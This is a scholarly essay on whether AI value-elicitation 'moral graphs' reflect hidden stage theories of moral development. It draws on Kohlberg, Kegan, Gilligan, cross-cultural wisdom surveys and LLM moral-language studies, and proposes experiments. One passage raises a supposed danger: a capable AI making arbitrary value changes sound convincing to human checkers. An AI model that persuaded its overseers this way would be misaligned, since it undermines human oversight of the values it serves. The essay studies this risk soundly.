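| Transition | Kohlberg | Kegan | Gilligan | Without a ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious Adherence to Faith-anchored personal growth | Perhaps conventional to postconventional, but the reasons are missing | Order 3 to order 4, if "personal" means examined | Second level to third, if the believer begins to count her own needs | Closeness to God was the point of adherence all along |
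| Inspiring Discipline to Igniting Curiosity | No clear stage, as neither value is about right and wrong | Order 3 to order 4, or a return to one's own wishes | Closer attention to what the child needs, but no change of level | Curiosity reaches the same achievement more effectively |
| Following intuition to engaging with one's confusion | No clear stage | A feeling that governed the person becomes something to examine | Second transition, if the confusion is about whose needs count | The person trusted intuition to reveal what matters, and examining the confusion reveals more |
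| A list of viewpoints, then mentors or guided exploration, then critical thinking | More points of view, then a judgment of one's own | Other people's views become material for one's own | Mentors add a relationship, which the last step leaves out | The list was there to help the person understand |

"Faith-anchored personal growth" won its branch of the graph, but Klingefjord and colleagues don't report a direct vote between it and "Religious Adherence", so the first row may describe several arrows or a comparison that nobody made. The Meaning Alignment Institute describes the other two transitions that involve no homework, and says participants broadly agreed about them.

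Kohlberg's scale fits badly because two of the four transitions have no clear stage on it, and the other two fit only if we supply reasons that the cards leave out. Gilligan's levels fit under conditions that we can't check. Kegan's orders fit every row, at least on one reading, but the reason they fit makes this weaker evidence for a hidden ladder than it seems.

To clarify what mattered in an old value, people have to examine it, and Kegan's theory treats any value they can examine as one they have moved from subject to object. A convincing story about clarification will therefore nearly always resemble development in Kegan's sense, whether or not its writer or its readers believe in orders of mind. This resemblance follows from the designers' definition of "wiser", so we can't infer from it what the voters were thinking. The definition also doesn't commit the designers to Kegan's theory,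 because a person can clarify one value in one context and remain at the same order in everything else.

The crude ladder implies a sharper prediction. If GPT-4 or the voters equate wisdom with independence, the arrows should point from relying on authority to relying on oneself. The religious transition and the move from discipline to curiosity both fit. The fourth transition fits best, because it places a person's own critique of the perspectives above a mentor's help. But following intuition already means relying on oneself, and participants ranked it below a slower, less confident way of deciding. They seem to have cared about how well a person thinks, at least in that case.

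Three transitions out of four is a weak pattern. The designers picked these examples from a graph of 100 arrows, presumably to appeal to their readers, who mostly admire curiosity and critical thinking. The remaining arrows could show a stronger pattern or none.

A secular observer might also miss one reading of the religious transition. Many evangelical Christians place a personal relationship with God at the centre of their faith and are suspicious of people who merely keep the rules. A voter from such a church could prefer "Faith-anchored personal growth" because it seems more devout. The participant in the transcript follows the Bible as the truth and not as an aid to her growth, so she would probably see the same change as a shift of focus rather than a gain in devotion.

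### What people want from a chatbot

Participants might favour conscience and critical thinking because of their views about chatbots rather than about human maturity. The designers asked what ChatGPT should consider when it answers. Someone can think that the girl ought to obey her church and also think that a chatbot shouldn't tell her so. If that person prefers a card about personal conscience, it is because they think a chatbot's role should be limited. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a language model may differ from the best values for a human in the same situation, and mention therapy as an example.

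This explanation fits the cards better than the votes. People wrote their cards to answer a question about ChatGPT, but they voted on whether a person in a story had become wiser. A voter who kept the chatbot in mind could still have answered yes to a story about leaving the decision to the user. If so, the arrows record a view about the proper role of a chatbot rather than a ranking of human values.

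The value "Informed Autonomy" shows how hard these explanations are to separate. Klingefjord and colleagues used a language model to find 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. These conversations produced 20 values, and "Informed Autonomy" was the most common, appearing in 22 per cent, or about 13 conversations. As they counted arrows from more participants, this value rose in the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. They conclude that the moral graph can bring expert values to the top without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are.

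A follower of Kohlberg might say instead that autonomy rises because people recognise a later stage. A sceptic might add that the value gained its position from arrows, which start with GPT-4's proposals, rather than from direct votes, which don't need a story. The designers' explanation is also plausible, because women who have faced the decision may know best what helps. But the woman who matured in her faith had also considered an abortion, when she believed she was pregnant, and she drew the opposite lesson. If experience makes someone an expert, she is one too. About three-quarters of the conversations that the designers counted as expert also led to some value other than "Informed Autonomy".

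### Do language models favour late-stage language?

If GPT-4 used a ladder of moral stages in the trial, it must have learned it in training. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, tested whether language models talk like people at Kohlberg's highest stages. They gave 13 models six dilemmas: the Heinz dilemma, a runaway trolley, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. Each model answered directly, with step-by-step reasoning, and in the role of a moral philosopher. Another language model then assigned a stage to each of more than 600 answers.

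The results are nearly the reverse of what psychologists find in adults:

| Stage | Language models' answers | Rough share of human adults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

The scorer placed 86 per cent of the answers at Stages 5 and 6. All 13 models averaged between 5.00 and 6.00, and even Ministral 8B, the smallest, averaged 5.17. Asking the models for step-by-step reasoning raised the average from 5.20 to 5.48, and asking them to play a philosopher raised it to 5.61. Kasat and colleagues found that these differences were not statistically significant, though with only 13 models the test could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

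Kasat and colleagues suspect that training models on ratings produces this language, an effect they call "moral ventriloquism". The people or models that rate answers tend to reward talk of rights, dignity and avoiding harm, so a model learns to use such language for any moral problem. In support, they note that a model trained mainly for programming used a sparser moral vocabulary. But that model still averaged 5.33, higher than several general-purpose models, so its training must also have included whatever produces the high scores.

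Two of their arguments for ventriloquism are weaker than they look. They find it suspicious that each model scored at much the same stage on every dilemma, with averages ranging only from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley. Kohlberg would have expected this of a mature reasoner, because he thought each stage was a structured whole. They also report that some models gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for Stage 3 or 4 choices, but Kohlberg's theory doesn't assign choices to stages.

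It hardly matters for the moral graph whether the models reason or only sound as if they do, because people can still vote for a story that merely sounds mature.

The scoring is a more serious weakness. Kasat and colleagues compared three language models as scorers, and their averages were close, at 5.35, 5.42 and 5.47. But all three had received the kind of training that supposedly produces postconventional language, so they may all tend to detect it where it is absent. No human scorers checked their scores. Kasat and colleagues also concede a possible circularity, since Kohlberg's highest stages describe much the same things that developers train models to talk about.

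The human figures are round numbers for adults in general, and the true proportions depend heavily on education and on the test. The paper also gives inconsistent values for the distance between models and humans, measured on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1. One caption gives a range of about 0.20 to 0.76 for the individual models, while another puts every model above 0.60, with a mean of 0.71. The pooled percentages in the table give a distance of about 0.36. These problems make the exact size of the gap unreliable, but the basic contrast holds because no plausible correction would make Stage 4 as common among the models as it is among adults.

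### From answering dilemmas to writing stories

GPT-4, which wrote the transition stories, was one of the three scorers in this study but was not among the 13 models tested. The closely related GPT-4o averaged 5.22, near the bottom of the group but still well into Stage 5. Developers have since released much stronger models, and a new trial would presumably use one of them. Because the 13 models came from several companies and scored so similarly, GPT-4 probably had the same tendency, but the results don't show whether later models still have it.

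The tasks also differ. Kasat and colleagues asked models what someone should do about a dilemma. GPT-4 received two values cards that participants had helped write and had to explain how a person might move from one to the other. A model that tends to talk about rights when giving its own opinion might still write a convincing story about a man who returns to his parents' faith. None of the three prompts in Kasat and colleagues' study asked for such a story, so their small effect doesn't show that a designer would struggle to get one.

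If the habit did carry over, we would expect stories to end in principle, conscience or universal respect. But the narrator of the discipline story doesn't appeal to rights or principles, and ends up doing what is enjoyable, which Kohlberg's scorers would hardly place at Stage 5. The interview transcript fits the prediction better, because GPT-4 speaks of respecting each individual's beliefs and keeps using that language when a participant rejects it. One story and one interview are far too little to measure a tendency, but they are a reason to look for late-stage language in the chatbot's questions and summaries as well as in its stories.

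Voters may share the habit or be open to it. Research on Kohlberg's stages found that people tend to prefer the most advanced moral statements they can understand. Kasat and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which human evaluators preferred language models' moral judgments to people's, and could identify the models' judgments only a little better than chance. If GPT-4 writes in a style that people already take for moral seriousness, they are partly agreeing with the style when they agree with its stories. This is an inference, since nobody in that experiment was judging a change from one value to another.

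Human votes at least let people reject what a model proposes, whereas a related project automates the evaluation. *Wise AI*, a page about the project, describes a prototype in which GPT-4 identifies the moral considerations in a situation, checks whether its current policies address them, and revises the policies if they don't. A companion tool judges which of two ways of responding is wiser. The page reports that the prototype is a significantly wiser chatbot. But because language models both write and judge the responses, a shared bias toward postconventional language could produce that result without any gain in wisdom.

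The designers at the Meaning Alignment Institute have considered this danger for much more capable systems. They hope that a superintelligent AI could add new values and arrows to a moral graph for humans to check, but they name three conditions. The reasoning behind an arrow must be hard to counterfeit, so that an AI can't make an arbitrary change sound good. Humans must still be able to check that reasoning. Finally, a series of sound steps must not lead to a biased or bizarre graph.

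The first condition already matters for the stories that GPT-4 wrote in 2023. The discipline story could easily be reversed, so that the narrator drifts from one enthusiasm to the next, finishes nothing, and then joins a rowing club, where a strict routine leads to the achievement the narrator had expected from curiosity.

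## Whether the gender and cultural critiques apply to AI value elicitation

Critics of the stage theories objected to whom the researchers interviewed, how they scored the answers, which values they left out, and whose ideal they put at the top. Each objection could apply to the moral graph even if no voter believes in stages. For example, a graph can leave out care because the cards have no way to express it.

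| What critics attacked | The charge against stage theorists | When it would hold for a moral graph |
|---|---|---|
| The sample | Kohlberg built his stages on interviews with American boys | The people who write cards and vote exclude or outnumber some group |
| The scoring | Early manuals gave caring answers a low stage | GPT-4 or the voters misread values that people express as care or obedience |
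| Omissions | The manual had no place for *ahimsa* or for a village's shared responsibility | A value cannot become a card, or loses its point on the way |
| The ideal at the top | The postconventional thinker is a Western liberal | The winning values express one group's picture of a wise person |

### Women in the sample, care on the cards

The sampling objection fails for gender. Klingefjord and colleagues balanced their 500 participants by sex, and women both wrote cards and voted. These women also had more freedom than those in later studies of Kohlberg's stages, because a value that matched no existing card became a new one, whereas scorers in those studies could only match women's answers to a manual based on boys. The Meaning Alignment Institute says it saw convergence across gender, although its first report breaks the survey results down only by party.

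The charge of omission is harder to judge. The card format suits an ethic of care better than Kohlberg's interview did. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should steal the drug, and Amy lost credit for looking for another way out. The chatbot asks what a person pays attention to in a particular situation, so someone like Amy can say she looks for who might get hurt. Care also appears in the graph, where one card was about fostering a healthy family environment, and voters did not rank it below one about igniting a child's curiosity.

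But the published cards mostly describe how ChatGPT should help "the user", while a person who reasons from care thinks about everyone the decision affects. One mother in Gilligan's study said that a woman has to be able to live with her decision, but that it should also depend on where the significant people in her life are. A card can include other people, as "Igniting Curiosity" does when it covers helping the user spark curiosity in others. But nothing in the format prompts participants to mention them, and GPT-4 can leave them out, as it did with the "Religious Adherence" card.

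### "Informed Autonomy" and the women Gilligan interviewed

The designers' best evidence that women's experience counts in the graph is the rise of "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion.

Only about 13 of these participants' 60 conversations led to "Informed Autonomy". The rest led to 19 other values, an average of two or three conversations for each. Klingefjord and colleagues do not report how often participants without this experience proposed the same value, so we can't tell whether the experience made any difference.

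Women facing the same decision sounded quite different when Gilligan interviewed them. They talked about selfishness, responsibility, and who would get hurt. The two results are compatible, partly because Gilligan asked women what they should do themselves, while the designers asked what a chatbot should consider when a stranger wants advice. So the difference doesn't have to mean that GPT-4 translated care into the language of rights, as a critic might conclude, or that Gilligan was wrong about women, as a defender of the graph might. One of the students Gilligan interviewed said that her main moral principle was not hurting other people, but also that on controversial issues such as abortion, the individual has to decide and follow their own conscience. A woman like her could reason about her own pregnancy in terms of care and still give the chatbot a card about autonomy.

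Gilligan's account of maturity also includes independent judgment. At her third level, people judge for themselves what is right, guided by a principle of nonviolence. One divorced woman told Gilligan that her father, her husband and her clergyman had always had more say than she did in what she should do, and that she had only recently realized she had never rebelled. Gilligan objected to theories that measure growth by separation from other people, but she still wanted women to make their own decisions.

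We can't infer from either group how common a value is among women. Gilligan says that her participants "weren't a sample", and the designers counted only participants who chose to mention an abortion to a chatbot.

Experience can also lead people to opposite conclusions. One Catholic woman in Gilligan's study arrived for an abortion saying she had always thought of it as "a fancy word for murder". She had thought the same about euthanasia until she looked after patients with no measurable brain activity and saw what their families were going through. She now believed there was a grey area. The participant behind the "Religious Adherence" card moved towards rejecting abortion instead. Both women know the decision firsthand, so we cannot tell from their experience alone which of them became wiser.

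### An American sample and a duty to parents

The objection about sampling is much stronger for culture than for gender. Klingefjord and colleagues recruited only Americans, because of cost, and concede that nobody knows how well the method would work in countries such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. They mention no quotas for religion, ethnicity or income.

Small groups within the United States also had little influence. A religious minority that makes up 2 per cent of the population would supply about 10 of the 500 participants and 30 of the 1,500 votes. Spread evenly over 100 arrows, that is three votes for every ten arrows. The software shows people stories close to their own values, so the minority's votes may cluster on the arrows its members care about most, but other voters would usually still outnumber them.

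The Meaning Alignment Institute expects people in other countries to agree more than surveys suggest. It points out that the World Values Survey asks people whether we depend too much on science and not enough on faith, but never asks what ways of living they think faith or science protects. The institute suspects that their reasons would differ less than their answers. This is plausible in some cases. The Brahmans who condemned a son for having a haircut after his father's death feared for the father's soul, and most people want to protect their parents. The institute's view is less plausible when people regard the duty itself as the reason.

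Suppose a man in Lagos says that a son must support his parents. The chatbot asks what good the rule enables, and he replies that they are his parents. When it asks about a time he lived by the rule, he describes sending money home every month and listening on the phone for signs that his mother was going without medicine. GPT-4 could write a good card from this, about noticing what one's parents need before they have to ask. He considers attending to those needs part of living well, which is enough for Klingefjord and colleagues to count it as a value.

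The card would still leave out his belief that a son must support his parents even if he finds no meaning in it. If another user wanted to stop sending money home, the card might lead ChatGPT to ask what the user's parents need, but not to tell him that he owes it to them. The "Religious Adherence" card similarly leaves out the participant's claim that only one religion is true.

The interview can therefore record what a duty requires without recording that it binds even people who don't feel it. Whether this is a fault depends partly on who is using the chatbot. A daughter whose relatives are pressing her into a marriage may be glad that it doesn't speak with their authority. But the designers want a model that people of every culture can consider wise, and many people would not call an adviser wise if it treated their obligations as optional.

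### Do people everywhere mean the same thing by "wise"?

Gilligan thought that psychologists had based their picture of maturity on men like Martin Luther, who rejected a self defined by others and declared "Here I stand". The winning value in the graph's religious branch, which stresses personal conscience, would fit that picture. If people everywhere associate wisdom with independence, the ideal at the top of the graph is not just American, though it could still be one-sided.

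Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, surveyed about 2,700 people in countries including Morocco, India, China, South Africa and Peru. Most participants compared one character with nine others. The ten were a scientist, a doctor, a teacher, a politician, a religious person, a fair person, people aged 12, 45 and 75, and the participant. For each pair, participants judged who was more likely to show each of 19 characteristics, such as thinking logically or caring for others' feelings, when facing a difficult choice with no clear right answer. They then rated how wise each character was.

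The answers followed the same two dimensions in all eight cultural regions the researchers compared. Reflective orientation includes thinking before acting, thinking logically, controlling one's emotions and applying past experience. Socio-emotional awareness includes caring for others' feelings, considering their perspectives and recognising that one might be wrong. Reflective orientation correlated more strongly with wisdom ratings (0.47) than socio-emotional awareness did (0.23).

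When two characters seemed equally reflective, participants tended to rate the more caring one as slightly less wise. For example, they considered the scientist wiser than the teacher, who seemed similarly reflective but more caring. Caring raised wisdom ratings a little only among highly reflective characters. The overall pattern resembles the ranking Gilligan objected to, in which care counts for less than clear thinking. But in North America the negative effect of caring was not statistically significant, so the result gives little reason to think that the trial's voters treated caring as a sign of less wisdom. Participants also rated female characters as very slightly less reflective than male ones.

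A person can think carefully before deciding to follow scripture, so reflection is not the same as independence. Still, participants rated the religious character as less reflective than themselves, and six of the other characters as more reflective. If voters have the same impression of religious people, a transition story that begins with a devout narrator may easily persuade them that the narrator has something to learn.

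Rudnev and colleagues found good evidence that people in many countries associate wisdom with some of the same qualities. But the researchers supplied the 19 characteristics, which came mostly from earlier research on wisdom. The list did not include obedience or prayer, so participants could not give them any weight. The closest item, paying attention to nature or divinity, was one of three that related differently to the two dimensions in different regions. The researchers also used convenience samples, and those from the United States and Canada consisted of university students.

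Many of the same researchers later studied independence more directly in *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds* (Grossmann, Rudnev and colleagues, 2025). They presented everyday dilemmas to 3,517 people in 12 countries. In one, a farmer must choose between helping a neighbour and finishing his own planting. Participants chose the wisest of four ways to decide: following a gut feeling, thinking it through alone, taking friends' advice, or taking the most common advice from strangers. In the first round, 36 to 61 per cent of each sample chose thinking alone, the most common choice in most places, and 9 to 19 per cent chose friends' advice. In two Indigenous communities in Ecuador and Peru, an estimated 71 per cent of judgments favoured a gut feeling or thinking alone over advice.

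People who saw themselves mainly in terms of their relationships were more open to advice, but differences between the samples explained only 3 per cent of the variation in how people preferred to decide. Pittwire (2025) reports that this similarity between cultures surprised the researchers most.

These results weaken the simplest version of the cultural critique, that only Westerners connect wisdom with deciding for oneself. They also suggest that the same preference could shape moral graphs in other countries, and widespread agreement would not make it correct. But Grossmann and colleagues only considered advice from friends or strangers, not from parents, elders, clergy or scripture. They also asked how a person should reach a decision, whereas Shweder and Miller were more interested in which duties people recognise when they make one. A farmer who thinks the matter through alone may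 still conclude that God requires him to help his neighbour, and people in different countries could agree that a wise son thinks for himself but disagree about what he owes his parents.

### Does approval answer the charge?

Defenders of the method can point out that about 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process. The Meaning Alignment Institute adds that Republicans were even stronger than Democrats in endorsing the values they had submitted and voted for, and more often found that the process clarified what mattered to them. This contrasts with Rest's test of moral judgment, on which conservatives score lower, and is good evidence that the interview does not put conservatives off. But people can be happy with their own card and still see it lose the vote, so their approval of the card doesn't show that the ranking is fair.

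The designers also limit each arrow to a context, such as when the user is in distress. A value based on authority could therefore be judged wiser in one context and less wise in another. Their example contexts describe the user's situation, but one participant wanted her card used only with Christians, which would in effect make the user's tradition a context too. The designers could meet much of the cultural objection by allowing contexts such as "when the user shares this faith". The model would then have to find out what the user believes, and it might hold a user to a tradition they were trying to leave.

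If no further value resolves a conflict, Klingefjord and colleagues leave the conflict out of the graph. They did this about 4 per cent of the time, and say it leaves room for the model's discretion. This protects dissenters, but only when enough of them vote on the same arrow for the designers to notice. The model's discretion may not be neutral either. Kasat and colleagues found that language models' responses mostly resemble those of people at Kohlberg's highest stages, so relying on that discretion could bring back the ideal that critics wanted to keep out.

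It is more impressive that people whose own value had lost accepted the result. But although 89 per cent of participants overall called their value's position fair, most of one group could still have disagreed. If all 500 answered, about 55 did not accept their value's position. Suppose that 75 participants had proposed values based on obedience or tradition. If all 55 objectors were among them, nearly three-quarters of that group would have rejected the result. The designers do not break the figure down by type of value, so we don't know whether anything like this happened.

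Approval also means less when it follows a persuasive story. Participants read three of GPT-4's transition stories before judging their card's position. Someone who then accepted a neighbouring value as wiser may have understood it better or been swayed by a well-told story.

People may also accept a low ranking of their own values because they have learned it elsewhere. One nineteen-year-old in Gilligan's study tried to criticise people gently and in private, while her boyfriend told them immediately what he thought. She said his way was better but she could never do it. If she had taken part in the trial, she might have called it fair to rank frankness above tact. Gilligan would say she had learned to undervalue her own way of treating people, but she may simply have noticed that she was too timid.

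Critics can take this argument too far. If they explain away the agreement of every woman or believer who accepts a ranking, no answer from participants could ever count in the graph's favour. They would also be claiming to understand the participants better than the participants understand themselves, which is what they accused Kohlberg of. When people whose own value was ranked lower approve of the ranking, their approval is evidence that it is fair. It would be much better evidence if they had first read an equally good story in defence of their own value.

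### The risk of keeping only popularity

Designers could avoid imposing anyone's idea of growth by counting how many people hold each value instead of asking which is wiser, but this would hurt some of the groups that the cultural critics want to protect. A value that only 2 per cent of people hold would lose such a count, though it can win in a moral graph if other people recognise it as wiser than their own. Klingefjord and colleagues also reject popular or average values, because relying on them would mean "choosing the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge".

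Designers could instead look for statements that people from different groups all support. In an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. Klingefjord and colleagues list some that won broad support, including that the AI should be fun and that it should always do the right thing. Rules this vague don't offend people of any culture because they barely constrain what the chatbot does.

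A count of current values would also treat a person's past and present views as equally good. For the divorced woman in Gilligan's study, an early survey might have recorded deference as a value and a later one something else, but neither would have shown that she had come to see a mistake in her earlier view. Gilligan must be able to call such a change an improvement, because she argues that women can outgrow an ideal of self-sacrifice that people around them admire. Gilligan could do this without her three levels if the woman herself can explain what she had failed to see.

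## How to test wiser-than judgments for a hidden ladder

The first trial's results fit several explanations because participants saw only the stories GPT-4 wrote, and the graph doesn't include the participants' reasons. New trials could distinguish between these explanations. Nobody appears to have run such tests on a moral graph, so the designs here are proposals, and their vote counts and coefficients are invented for illustration.

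Some of the work could begin with existing data. The Meaning Alignment Institute released an export of the first graph and open data about participants' contributions, but nobody appears to have published a reanalysis of the votes. Researchers could rate the existing cards for signs of a ladder, but they couldn't learn how participants would have voted on stories that GPT-4 didn't write.

### What each explanation predicts

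| Explanation | Equally good stories in both directions | Stage ratings, with clarification held constant | People's own accounts of moving towards tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters look for clarification | Voters prefer the direction that clarifies, whether it climbs the stages or descends them | Do not predict votes | Accepted as often as other accounts that explain as much |
| Voters use a ladder | Voters prefer the direction that climbs | Predict votes | Accepted less often |
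| Only GPT-4 uses a ladder, and voters go along with it | Voters say yes to both | Predict which stories GPT-4 writes, but not how people vote on them | Accepted as often as moves away from tradition |
| Voters favour their own group's values | Different groups prefer different directions | Predict votes in some groups, and may predict the opposite in others | Accepted mainly by traditional voters |

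The second and third explanations could produce identical moral graphs. To tell them apart, researchers would need to show people the stories that GPT-4 left out.

### Telling each story in both directions

For each pair of values, researchers would prepare two equally good stories, one in which the narrator moves from value A to value B and one in which the narrator moves from B to A. They would randomly assign each participant one story, so that nobody compares the two, and ask whether the narrator became wiser.

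The analysis uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the number of yes votes divided by the number of no votes. An even split gives zero. Half the difference between the two stories' log-odds is the direction effect, which shows how much voters prefer one order to the other. The average of the two is the general tendency to say yes. Suppose 100 people read each story:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
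| Yes to the story that climbs the stages | 80 (log-odds 1.39) | 80 (log-odds 1.39) |
| Yes to the reverse story | 30 (log-odds −0.85) | 75 (log-odds 1.10) |
| Direction effect | 1.12 | 0.14 |
| Tendency to say yes | 0.27 | 1.24 |
| Expected yes votes for the climbing story without that tendency | 75% | 54% |

A trial that showed voters only the climbing story would get 80 per cent approval in both cases and produce the same arrow. In Case 1 the voters prefer that direction, but in Case 2 the stories produced nearly all of the approval, and GPT-4 could have reversed the arrow by writing the opposite story. The institute worried that more capable systems could make arbitrary changes sound good in this way.

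With 100 readers per story, the margin of error on the direction effect is about plus or minus 0.33, so the effect in Case 2 could easily be zero. With 15 readers per story, the margin grows to about 0.85. Since the first trial averaged at most 15 votes per arrow, a new trial would need many more people or fewer pairs.

A large direction effect for one pair of values doesn't show that people are relying on a ladder, because the value higher on the ladder may also clarify the lower one. Researchers would need to test many pairs, including some in which the more traditional value clarifies the other.

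The closest published precedent concerns a different judgment. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two experiments from 2014 on how people interpret changes in others. In the first, 803 Americans read short descriptions of someone whose behavior had changed. Half read about a change for the better, for instance in how someone treats ethnic minorities, and half read about the reverse. Participants were more likely to attribute changes for the better to the person's "true self", their deepest and most essential part. The effect was clear, though smaller than in the original experiment.

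Those descriptions gave no reasons for the change, so participants must have relied on their own ideas of what is good. Researchers testing a moral graph could do the same by showing a third group only the two values and their order. If these voters still prefer the climbing direction, GPT-4's stories can't be the cause. Lee and Feldman also included neutral changes, such as switching between cats and dogs. Anyone who says that coming to prefer cats made the narrator wiser is probably agreeing with every change they are shown.

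### How much a good story can do

The reversal test requires equally good stories, but researchers may not be able to judge fairly whether the stories are equally good. Raters who think obedience is immature will find stories that end in obedience less convincing. If a writer improves those stories until the ratings match, they will be better than the stories they are compared with, and the test could miss a ladder that voters share with the raters.

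It would be safer to match features that raters can assess without deciding who became wiser, such as length and the number of reasons. Research on persuasion suggests matching narrative features too. *ARGUS* (2026) rates how story-like texts are on ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to challenge their views, along with features such as suspense, surprise and the sequence of events. It finds that more story-like texts tend to be more persuasive. This is a correlation in texts written by people, but a reversal test could easily go wrong if one narrator has a dramatic awakening and the other just reports a change of mind.

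Language models can write persuasively enough for this to matter. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 7 studies with 17,422 participants and concluded that models can match people at persuasion. Differences in how the studies used the models explained about 82 per cent of the variation in results. That figure is probably too high because it is based on only 12 estimates, but it is still a good reason to measure persuasion in this task rather than rely on a figure from political messages or advertising.

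Matching the arguments may not be enough either. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that the chatbot's advice influenced participants' judgments about whether to sacrifice one life to save five, even when it came without an argument. Participants in a moral graph trial might similarly treat the existence of a story as a recommendation. The reversal test can handle this, because a recommendation that helps both stories equally makes participants more likely to say yes but doesn't change the direction effect.

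### Does stage predict the votes?

In the second test, raters who haven't seen the votes would score each card for moral stage and for how strongly it expresses care or justice. A separate group would judge how much each value in a pair clarifies the other. Researchers could then check whether stage still predicts the votes when the two values clarify each other equally.

They could do this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons between pairs into a single scale. It gives every item a strength. The chance that one item beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two, so a value with strength 3 would beat a value with strength 1 in 75 per cent of votes. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) describes a version that explains these strengths by the items' features. For a moral graph, the equation could be:

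log-odds of yes to a move from A to B = *t* + *a* × (stage of B − stage of A) + *b* × (care in B − care in A) + *c* × (how far B clarifies A − how far A clarifies B)

Here *t* is the tendency to say yes. It works like home-field advantage in sport, with the narrator's new value as the home team. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the model can include home-field advantage. Presentation order is a familiar problem in this kind of research. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) lists it, along with the judge's background and attention, as something that can affect a comparison.

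Suppose *a* is 0.50 when researchers leave clarification out of the equation. If *a* falls to 0.10 when they include it, a card one stage above an otherwise equal rival would win only about 52 per cent of votes, setting aside the tendency to say yes. Voters would mostly have been responding to clarification. If *a* falls only to 0.40, the higher card would win about 60 per cent, and clarification would not explain its advantage.

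A negative *b* would mean voters rank care below justice even when stage and clarification are equal. That would support Gilligan's complaint more directly than comparing men's and women's votes, because men and women differ only slightly in how much they use care.

Even a large *a* would show only that stage, or something correlated with it, influences the votes, but not that voters presuppose a theory of stages. Higher-stage cards may mention more of the people a decision affects, and a voter can approve of that without having any view about how people develop. The equation relates votes to features of the cards and does not include the voters' reasons.

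To test for presupposition more directly, researchers could vary what voters believe about development. One group would learn that most people in the narrator's community make this change as they grow older. A second would learn that most people there hold the new value at every age, and a third would learn nothing. If the first group said yes more often than the second, some voters would be treating normal development as a reason in itself. The second group is needed because people may respect a value just because it is common. Lee and Feldman found that participants were slightly more inclined to see a change as reflecting someone's true self when they thought it fitted social norms. However, a voter who believes, for Kohlberg's reasons, that later stages are better might ignore the information about age, so finding no difference between the groups would not rule out every ladder.

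The ratings are the weak point of the second test. Stage raters may favor elaborate wording, scoring "reflecting on the tensions within one's commitments" above "thinking again about a promise". Researchers could check this by giving raters plain and elaborate versions of the same card. Many cards also lack the reasons that determine a stage, so raters need a "can't tell" option. Raters should score reliance on authority separately, so that researchers can also test for the crude ladder.

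Clarification ratings could also hide a ladder. If raters think any move towards independence clarifies something, holding clarification constant will remove the effect researchers are looking for. The test would be nearly useless for Kegan's theory, on which clarifying a value almost always looks like development. Even for Kohlberg's stages, a correlation of 0.8 between stage and clarification would make the margin of error on *a* about 1.7 times as large as if the two were uncorrelated.

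Fang and colleagues explain that the Bradley–Terry model can't represent cycles like the one in the first moral graph. Analysts who use the model also usually assume that the pairs were chosen without regard to the items' strengths, but GPT-4 looked for pairs in which one value might be wiser. New trials should therefore choose some pairs at random. They should also bring back the option to answer that two values are unrelated or parallel, which analysts can count as a tie instead of a win for the old value.

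### Comparing groups pair by pair

An average can hide a disagreement between groups. Suppose secular and evangelical participants both say yes to 60 per cent of stories, but the secular participants mostly approve of moves towards personal conscience and the evangelicals of moves towards scripture. Their totals are identical, although they disagree about nearly every religious pair. Conversely, *Checking Equity*, a tutorial on detecting bias in tests, shows that two groups can differ in their total scores even when no question is biased.

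Test designers deal with this by looking for differential item functioning. They match people from different groups who have the same overall level of whatever the test measures, then check whether the groups answer a particular question differently. For a moral graph, researchers could match people by how often they say yes overall, for example by comparing secular and evangelical participants who said yes to 12 of 20 stories. If about 70 per cent of each group accepts the move from discipline to curiosity, that pair of values works the same way for both. A move from religious adherence to personal conscience would show differential item functioning if 75 per cent of the secular participants accepted it but only 40 per cent of the evangelicals did.

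*Registered Report*, a study of political differences in how people answer questionnaires, distinguishes uniform differences, where the gap between groups is the same at every overall level, from nonuniform ones, where the gap depends on the level. If the gap between secular and evangelical voters appears only among those who are hard to please, the others may be accepting whatever story they read. In the study's American and Dutch data, the differences linked to politics were all small, with effect sizes below 0.25, but the questionnaires did not cover judgments about who had become wiser.

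Researchers would also have to choose which groups to compare, and "Indian" or "religious" may be too broad. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* describes a method that repeatedly splits judges by their characteristics wherever their rankings differ, then fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each subgroup. It might show that weekly churchgoers in two countries agree with each other more than with their secular neighbours. Both this method and matching need many votes, and the three stories each participant judged in the first trial are far too few to estimate anyone's overall tendency.

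Matching works only if the groups treat some pairs alike. Test designers call these anchoring items, and *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to proceed when they are unknown. If most stories lead away from tradition, traditional voters will say yes less often overall. Matching will then group them with unusually sceptical secular voters, and the gap on each religious pair will look smaller than it is. Using equal numbers of stories in each direction would reduce this problem.

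The method also can't detect a ladder that every group shares, such as a belief that wise people think for themselves, because no pair would stand out.

### People's own accounts of change

Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that real transition stories from participants' chats might one day replace the ones GPT-4 writes. Collecting such stories would also make a good fourth test. Researchers would ask people to describe a time when they changed what they pay attention to in a certain kind of decision, what they used to do, and what led them to change. The questions would avoid words such as "growth" and "wiser". Researchers would recruit both people who had joined a religious community and people who had left one, since a general sample might contain few of either.

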